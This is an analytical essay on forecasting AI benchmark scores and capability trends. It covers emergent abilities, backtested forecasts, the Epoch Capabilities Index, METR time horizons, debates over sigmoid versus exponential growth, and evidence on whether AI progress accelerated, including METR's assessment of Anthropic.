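Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of the model to random values and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture scored around or above chance. The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers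 used a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. But the split mainly reflected whether the copies had learned to answer in the right format, a much simpler ability than solving an unfamiliar game.

Luck matters more when forecasting the best score than when forecasting a typical model's score. If each new model has a 20% chance of acquiring a missing ability, five independent attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. AI companies use similar methods and data, so their attempts aren't independent and the true chance would be lower. Even so, the best score can jump while most models still lack the ability.

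*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why abilities appear suddenly. The researchers could bring out an ability earlier than in normal training by altering a handful of attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. Larger models learned the necessary patterns faster on average, but the timing was random. Overall loss can still fall smoothly because it averages over many small, sudden gains. By the same reasoning, scores should rise fairly steadily on a benchmark that draws on many separate skills and are more likely to jump on one that depends on a single missing skill.

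### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. All-or-nothing scoring then affects the learning itself, because a model that never gets a full answer right receives almost no useful feedback.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long plateaus followed by sudden gains in models from two families, Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) and Nemotron (14 billion). The tasks included programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. The name refers to grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time and then learns a general rule. The reported gains are on the training problems, so they are weaker evidence about scores on unseen tests. One run collapsed when training continued.

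*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. At first, nearly all the rewards on long problems come from lucky guesses, which teach the model little. Once the model starts to produce complete solutions, it gets useful feedback and improves quickly. This delay happens during training, so giving partial credit in the final test wouldn't remove it.

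### What a forecaster can use

A score of 1% on multi-step tasks isn't enough to tell how close a model is to solving them. The model may not be far off, since it could be getting 80% of the steps right.

A smooth underlying measure would help forecasters distinguish these cases only if they could see it before the score crossed the threshold. Developers can track loss and partial progress during training, but outsiders often get a single score after release and can't rescore answers to hidden tasks.

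When a question resolves on an all-or-nothing score, which counts a task only if every step is correct, a small error in the estimated accuracy per step can change the answer. Suppose a forecaster expects 95% accuracy per step at the deadline, with an error of two percentage points either way. On 20-step tasks, the expected score ranges from 23% to 54%. Reaching 50% requires 96.6% accuracy per step.

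The calculation applies only roughly to games, because a player can often recover from a mistake. A model that detects its errors will have a higher success rate than p^L, but one that misunderstands the rules may fail at every step.

### When the recipe changes

These experiments mostly keep the model's design, training data and training method fixed, but forecasting questions usually allow any system, including one built in a new way. In an early example from Wei and colleagues, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, but Google's PaLM scored above chance with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Better data and changes to the design may explain the difference, although nobody tested each change separately. A forecast based on the size LaMDA or GPT-3 would have needed to succeed would have predicted success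 too late.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their size or design differs, as long as their pretraining data is the same. Companies change their data between models, so outsiders can't assume that successive releases with the same loss have similar abilities.

Forecasters can also be too quick to conclude that progress requires a new method. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute and without the major redesign they had proposed.

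Experiments with a fixed training recipe can't measure how often developers find better recipes or how much each one raises scores. Forecasters have to estimate both from the record of released models.

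## How well fitted trends have predicted later scores

A backtest shows how well a forecasting method would have worked in the past. The forecaster picks a cut-off date, hides every later result, fits a curve to the rest and extends it over the hidden period. The differences between predicted and actual scores are the method's errors. Repeating this with several cut-off dates makes the findings depend less on the choice of date.

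Researchers usually report one of two averages. The mean absolute error is the average size of a miss. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large misses more weight. Misses of 2, 2, 2 and 14 points have a mean absolute error of 5 points and an RMSE of 7.2.

A backtest is fair only if the fit uses no information from after the forecast date, which is easy to get wrong with combined indexes. Epoch AI re-estimates old ECI values when new results arrive, so today's ECI for a 2024 model depends partly on scores from 2025 and 2026. A backtest that uses today's values may look more accurate than a real forecast would have been.

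### Predicting scores from training compute

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning a 100,000-fold range of training compute. It uses MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

They first estimated each model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, then calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of size and data would need to reach the same loss. This put models with very different designs on one scale. They then fitted an S-curve relating this adjusted compute to benchmark score, using only the models with less compute, and used it to predict the scores of the models with more.

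The predicted average scores were off by a mean of 6 percentage points across a tenfold rise in compute. The error grew as the researchers extrapolated further.

Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but some errors were much larger, particularly on tasks scored by multiple choice. The curves still beat chance and a baseline that used each task's average score.

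The researchers hid the models with the most compute, some of which may have been released before models used in the fit. The 6-point error is therefore a better guide to how accurately compute predicts scores than to how accurate forecasts with a deadline are. They also could not predict far ahead from low-scoring models alone, because scores rise so steeply once they start to improve.

### Six routes from a date or compute to a score

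Forecasters who predict scores from training compute must also estimate when models will be trained with that much compute. Epoch AI extrapolated that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, which it treats as human level, at about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, with a 90% chance by 5 × 10²⁶. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles every nine months. At that rate, the roughly eightfold increase between Epoch's two figures takes more than two years. Companies have also stopped publishing the training compute of most leading models.

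Pimpale and his co-authors compared forecasts based on release date with forecasts based on compute. They predicted benchmark scores either directly from one of these or by first predicting a general measure of ability. One measure was the first principal component, the single number that best summarises a model's results across several benchmarks. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used a straight line to predict ability from date or compute, and an S-curve to predict the score from ability.

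They tested the six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. After sorting the models by date into four equal groups, they fitted each route to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to three and tested it on the fourth. Only models that set a record counted towards the error. These are the RMSEs, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points:

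| Measure of ability in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicted the principal component from the release date, then the benchmark score from the principal component. The worst method also used a measure of ability, so using one did not always help. The ranking of methods is uncertain because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. An error of 8 points over a few months is weak evidence of how large the error would be over a year.

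In a separate test, the researchers predicted each model's benchmark score from its known ability. The RMSE was still 0.068 with the principal component and 0.080 with Elo. That test covered all models, so the figures are not directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that much of the error comes from converting ability into a score, and even a perfect forecast of general progress would not remove that error.

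### Forecasts that have come due

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks that test models as agents, using tools over many steps. They predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo. This was their second-best method, but they chose it because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1.

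Their main forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assumed the best published harnesses. For RE-Bench, they had only results from METR, which had put little effort into its harness.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result around that time |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | above 1 |

The SWE-bench result comes from OpenAI's February 2026 audit. The other two come from Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who reviewed her own 2025 forecasts on the Effective Altruism Forum. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic rebuilt. Counting the missing fortieth task as a failure would make the score 80%.

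The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high, or about 0.46 logits. The best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been 62.2%, so the forecast of 87% about a year later implied a pace of roughly 0.11 logits a month. At that pace, the forecast was about four months too early. The fitted curve also had a ceiling of 100%, although many of the tasks later turned out to be faulty.

On Cybench the forecast was 16 points too low. The researchers expected the best score to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. On RE-Bench they expected a score of 1 in December 2026, about a year after a model actually reached it. The actual date fell inside their 95% interval, but that interval was too wide to rule out much, running from August 2025 to May 2033.

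Pimpale and his co-authors warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering. That may explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but it makes the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified more surprising. The forecasts also depended on the harness. With their own simple harness, they got only 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, and they forecast 54% for harnesses of that kind in January 2026. Using that figure to forecast the best score would have given an answer 27 points too low.

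### Reading a score off a general index

A forecaster can also predict a benchmark score from a general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots models' scores against their ECI and fits an S-curve. The forecaster extends the ECI trend to the deadline and reads the expected score off the curve. This helps when a benchmark has too few results to show a trend of its own.

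Cotra used the method for her 2026 forecasts. The record ECI was 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She forecast a record of 169 by the end of 2026. On Epoch AI's curve, that corresponds to about 85% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. She lowered her forecast to about 80% because she expected progress to slow near the ceiling. For Tier 4, the hardest problems, she used the score the ECI implied.

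By early October 2026, Cotra's ECI forecast was close to being met. In September, Epoch AI listed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, at 167. That is a gain of 13 points over Gemini 3 Pro in nine and a half months, or about 16 points a year. At the pace Cotra used, the record would gain another three or four points by the end of the year, although it rises in steps rather than steadily. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

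The implied score for Tier 4 was much less accurate. Tier 4 is harder than the lower tiers, so an ECI of 169 should have implied a score below 85%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for a model with a slightly lower ECI. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, after Cotra made her forecast, which may explain part of the difference. But Ho and colleagues had also warned of errors in this direction on new, hard benchmarks.

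Cotra also forecast that METR's longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so this forecast can't be properly checked. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a 15-point gain would mean three doublings, to about 39 hours rather than 24. Cotra's 80th percentile was around 40 hours. Comparing two trend lines in this way can show that forecasts that look equally reasonable are inconsistent with each other.

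### How much the index can support

Good evidence supports the first step, from date to general ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and its measure of capability across 757 models, where 1 would mean that every newer model was more capable. It also notes that almost any competent measure would pass a check against release date.

Ho and colleagues ran a stricter test by fitting their capability trend only to models released before September 2024. The trend slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They deliberately chose a cutoff that made prediction difficult, just as the first reasoning models were appearing, and every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. The trend therefore stayed useful through a major change of method, although one test is not enough to show that it would remain useful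 through another.

The accuracy of the second step, predicting a particular score from ability, depends heavily on how much data the benchmark has. Ho and colleagues' model explained 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. These figures measure the model's fit to scores it had already used, so forecasts are likely to do worse.

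A shared upward trend can also make benchmarks seem more closely related than they are. If newer models do better on both maths and coding tests, the two sets of scores will correlate even if progress in maths has no effect on coding. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) tested this by adjusting every benchmark for release date, which reduced the share of common variation explained by the main capability factor from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so its size is unclear. An index may predict the general rise in scores well but be poor at predicting which benchmark will move early.

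Forecasts also become less accurate as they extend beyond the models used to make them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares several methods of predicting a new model's ability from older models. For all but one, the error grew as the new model surpassed the strongest older one by a wider margin. The exception used a judge to compare two models' written work on the same tasks. This method needs the new model's output, so it cannot be used before the model exists.

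### The dispute over the shape of the curve

All these methods assume that ability keeps rising at about the same pace. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged that assumption using METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had fitted an exponential, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Ge and his co-authors fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve:

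h = γ/(1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The fitted curve had its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection point in June 2025 implies that the horizon could never exceed twice its level that month. The record at the end of 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes. Even if the horizon had already been that high in June, the ceiling would have been under 10 hours.

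The fitting method helps explain the early inflection. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons dominated the fit. A 10% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes counted 1,600 times as much as a 10% miss on one of 4 minutes. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage misses count equally. The sigmoid had a squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two methods minimised different errors. They also judged the fit on the same models used to make it.

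Their second model treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from learning to reason, each following its own sigmoid. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The researchers prove that a series of technologies that each follow a sigmoid can keep growth roughly exponential, as long as a new one takes over when the last one slows. After the last inflection point, growth levels off. They say the data cannot be used to determine whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive.

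This second model is harder to dismiss than the single sigmoid. Its predictions stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 gave little evidence for one over the other. The researchers described continued exponential growth as plausible and offered their model as a credible alternative.

### What happened to the sigmoid

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026 with a chart showing that the next model released landed above the single sigmoid. He argued that every exponential eventually levels off, but not necessarily when someone is analysing it.

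Later measurements support his criticism of the single sigmoid. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in the same month as the paper, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates exceed the 10-hour limit. The first is weak evidence by itself because its confidence interval began at 5 hours. The second is stronger, although METR has few tasks of that length.

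The same results do not confirm METR's original curve. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the record at the end of 2025 would have grown to only six or seven hours by February. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly twice that, but its interval includes six and seven hours. One new estimate can rule out a low ceiling without showing whether growth is steady or speeding up.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, but needs a much larger gain to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

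A bend in the time-horizon curve can therefore come from the tasks rather than from a change in the pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian think the relationship could become unusually flat or steep again as METR adds longer tasks. They do not dispute the exponential trend in the existing data, and these irregularities did not create it. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, the result was almost identical to METR's original curve after rescaling.

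They tested their method by hiding whole families of similar tasks and predicting which of those tasks models would solve. It did better than the standard method on all 12 measures they tried. This is a good test of how to measure a model's horizon today, but it does not test forecasts of later models because the hidden tasks came from the same period.

### Testing the Lindy argument

Alexander's default for people without a detailed model of AI progress is Lindy's law, which, under several assumptions, gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

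The formula assumes that we observe the trend at a random point in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the trend has lasted T years, its total life is T/u. It will last at least t more years if u is below T/(T + t), which has a probability of T/(T + t). This probability is one half when t = T, so the median remaining life equals the trend's current age. The mean remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long, so Alexander's "on average, another seven years" makes sense only as a median.

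The start date matters even more. Alexander writes that the clock should run from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. If either break is real, his own rule gives a much higher probability of another change:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
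|---|---|---|
| 2017, the year Alexander gives for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the era of large-scale training | 7 years | 22% |
| April 2024, the break in the ECI | 2.1 years | 49% |
| October 2024, the break in time horizons | 1.6 years | 56% |

The change could be a speedup or a slowdown. Both breaks in 2024 were accelerations, so even a 50% chance of a change is not by itself a reason to lower a forecast.

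The random-moment assumption is also doubtful because people argue about a trend's future when it has become famous or alarming, and such moments may not be typical. Alexander chose solar power and birth rates as examples because the forecasts had failed, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail in general. The airspeed record, another of his examples, is a trend that did stop.

Forecasters also know something about data-centre construction, spending and chip supply, and Alexander agrees that a model built on such knowledge is better than Lindy's law when one is available. The law is most useful for ruling out extreme confidence. A forecaster with no specific evidence should not put the chance of a break in the trend within two years at 2% or 95%.

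### Where extrapolation is weakest

When a forecast relies on only a few scores near zero, a single task can change it by more than a year. Suppose the best model on a new 100-task benchmark solves 1 task, and three months later the best model solves 3. A straight line through the logits of those two scores reaches 50% about nine months after the second result. If the first model had solved 2 tasks, the line would take 25 months to get there.

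Taking the rate of progress from a general index removes part of this problem, but the forecaster still needs to know how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with that index. At 15.5 ECI points a year, going from 2% to 50% takes about 15 months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-1 and 38 months on one as flat as WeirdML. A new benchmark has too few mid-range scores to show which of these it will resemble.

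When Cotra registered her 2025 forecasts on 13 December 2024, FrontierMath was less than two months old and the best score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored around 24%. FrontierMath was the only benchmark in the survey on which Cotra underestimated progress, and she overestimated it on nearly all the others. No curve fitted to the FrontierMath scores available at the time could have predicted the jump, because almost all of those scores were close to zero.

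## Has the pace of progress itself changed?

A forecast based on a general trend multiplies the pace of progress by the time left, so an outdated pace can make it wrong even if everything else is right. One kind of break in a trend is a level shift, in which one model scores well above the old line and later models improve from there at the old rate. Another is a slope change, after which scores rise faster than before. Right after a strong release, nobody can tell which has happened, because a single high score fits both.

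### How researchers test for a break

The simplest description of progress is a straight line through a measure of AI ability over time. Researchers compare it with alternatives that allow the pace to change, such as a line that bends at a date estimated from the data, separate lines for two kinds of AI model, or a curve that keeps getting steeper.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, since it can copy the straight one by not bending. Researchers therefore penalise extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion:

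BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The best curve by this measure is the one with the lowest BIC. A straight line has two parameters, its starting level and its slope. A line with one bend has four, because it needs another slope and a date for the bend. With 16 data points, the two extra parameters add 5.5 to the BIC, so the bent line has a lower BIC only if it cuts the RSS by more than 29%. With 40 points, a cut of 17% is enough. A real change can therefore go undetected when there are few data points.

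Researchers can also backtest the curves by hiding the later data and seeing which curve predicts it best. A curve that fits the noise in the earlier data will tend to miss the later data.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared how well eight curves fit four measures of ability. The curves were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one bend (Epoch used BIC to decide whether to include it), and five accelerating curves. The gentlest accelerating curve adds a logarithmic speed-up to a straight line. The others are a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date.

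The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted everything after the cut-off, then added one data point and repeated the process. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each cut-off.

| Measure | Latest data in the first fit | Best curve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | June 2024 | Separate lines |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | January 2024 | Separate lines |
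| Index of several maths benchmarks | September 2024 | Separate lines |
| Index based on WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | One straight line |

On the three measures that sped up, reasoning models showed a level shift and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The researchers tested the rankings by dropping data points and checking whether a different curve then fit best. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters for long forecasts because separate lines imply a steady pace from now on, while an exponential implies a pace that keeps rising.

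Frequent releases can also look like faster progress because each one adds a data point. Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in a value for every day between records, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress there did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to reliably detect a change in pace. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of benchmarks may not have sped up.

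Epoch AI's test is good evidence that the pace changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change. At the start of 2024, nobody could have fitted a separate trend line for reasoning models because no company had released one.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that growth in the ECI record sped up by 90% in April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15.5. That date is several months before the first reasoning models. The method may explain the early date. It fits a line whose slope can change but which cannot jump, so if scores jumped, the line would have to steepen before the jump to pass through the points after it.

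### Doubling times depend on where the count starts

METR's January 2026 estimates for Time Horizon 1.1, the version with a larger set of tasks, show how much the starting year matters. The growth figures here follow from METR's doubling times:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

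Starting the trend fit at a later date gives the current pace more weight but leaves fewer models in the fit, so one unusual release can change the result a lot. A forecaster who picks the start date after looking at the chart may also mistake a chance run of strong results for a real change in the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending, because companies can raise that share quickly only while it is small.

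The best score on a benchmark can also start rising faster without any company improving faster, if a quickly improving company overtakes a slower leader. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found a similar pattern in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at 10 times, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. This kind of speed-up is useful to a forecaster, but it is not evidence that AI research in general has accelerated.

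*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one model is than another. If so, nobody can tell whether progress is accelerating, since stretching the top of the scale would turn steady progress into accelerating progress. An index that doesn't measure true distances in ability can still help forecast a single benchmark, as long as the index rises predictably and scores on the benchmark follow it.

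### A break that did not arrive on time

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs could make progress unusually fast that year, with, for example, a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that this had not happened. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, but there had been no very large jumps. He also thought the data fitted a one-time bump from o3 followed by a return to the old pace.

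Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. METR lists a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. At Greenblatt's pace, the record would have reached about seven and a half hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated about 12 hours for that model, with a wide interval that includes seven and a half. According to the newsletter thezvi, Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

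His 2025 argument rested on a specific mechanism, and companies did scale up reinforcement learning as he expected, but the horizon still fell far short of 8 hours by August. Someone forecasting a break in the trend before a deadline has to estimate both whether the cause is real and when its effects will appear.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, makes the strongest claim that the pace of progress has recently changed. Over about 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal benchmark scores, training data and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

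The Indian Express reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for doubts about what the scores measure.

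METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its researchers thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of it by October 2026, but that other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025. Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If the company's pace of progress only doubled, such self-reports are a poor guide to overall speed.

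Much of the evidence that the pace has changed comes from models the public cannot use. METR saw results for three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. In Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models, or about five months ahead of it, but Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the line. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and set no record, so its score doesn't rule out a faster pace at the frontier.

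Treating such a step as a new rate of progress can lead to absurd forecasts. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. At that pace, the horizon would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year. METR could confirm only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

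Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

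METR also gave reasons it might have overstated the change. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's staff disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

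A forecaster of best scores also has to consider other companies. Through September 2026, the ECI record across all companies rose at about its earlier pace, despite Anthropic's doubling. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

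Unreleased models are another explanation. If a company keeps its strongest models internal, faster progress there shows up on public leaderboards late or in one large jump, so the forecaster has to predict release decisions as well as ability. The company's public reports may not reveal the change in time either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, and judged that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

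### Faster scores and slower work

METR's update of 20 November examined publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and that this improvement was becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, although models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the update's tests of judgement. Exponential growth in time horizon is a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, so continued exponential growth is not by itself a sign that the trend has changed.

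Naam argues that extrapolated time horizons overstate both how long a task AI models can complete and how fast that length is growing. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some gap was expected, because specialists can finish a task perhaps ten times as fast as the generally skilled people METR times, but Naam's gaps are several times larger than that. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

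OpenAI's own data show faster gains on longer tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Applying METR's time-horizon formula to these four success rates helps reconcile the two pictures. If each task is assigned the length at the middle of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success rates also began to fall more gradually as tasks got longer. The calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in OpenAI's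 groups. Even so, it shows that progress on the same work can look fast at 50% success and nearly flat at 80%.

Naam's objection is therefore strongest for questions about reliable work. It gives less reason to lower a forecast for a benchmark with automatic scoring and a 50% threshold, because the result depends on how often models pass that test.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster with no reason to expect a break in the trend can start from a base rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden advances in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers measured each advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been rising by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at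 the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calls a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and the paper attributes these discontinuities to ten events. About 1.4% of new data points in a trend produced one. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten new data points would be 13%.

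Both percentages are too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that might contain discontinuities, so AI Impacts treats its result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and gives a rough guess that about 4 of the 50, or 8%, would meet the large and robust standard.

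For AI benchmarks, AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity is a bigger problem than the selection. At 15.5 ECI points a year, even a moderate discontinuity of ten years would require a jump of about 155 points, and GPT-5's total score is 150. A model that arrived a year early could decide a forecasting question but would fall far short of that definition. The survey is evidence against expecting a sudden jump equal to a century of progress, but it gives no rate for the smaller jumps that close gaps on benchmarks.

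It also shows that the rate of progress can change without a large jump. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, a moderate discontinuity, and yearly gains in the record then rose from 16 mph to 129 mph. The best rating among chess programs never moved more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018.

### What a faster pace does to the crossing date

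Suppose a score would reach its threshold in T months at the old pace. If the pace becomes k times as fast after m months, the score gets there after

m + (T − m)/k months.

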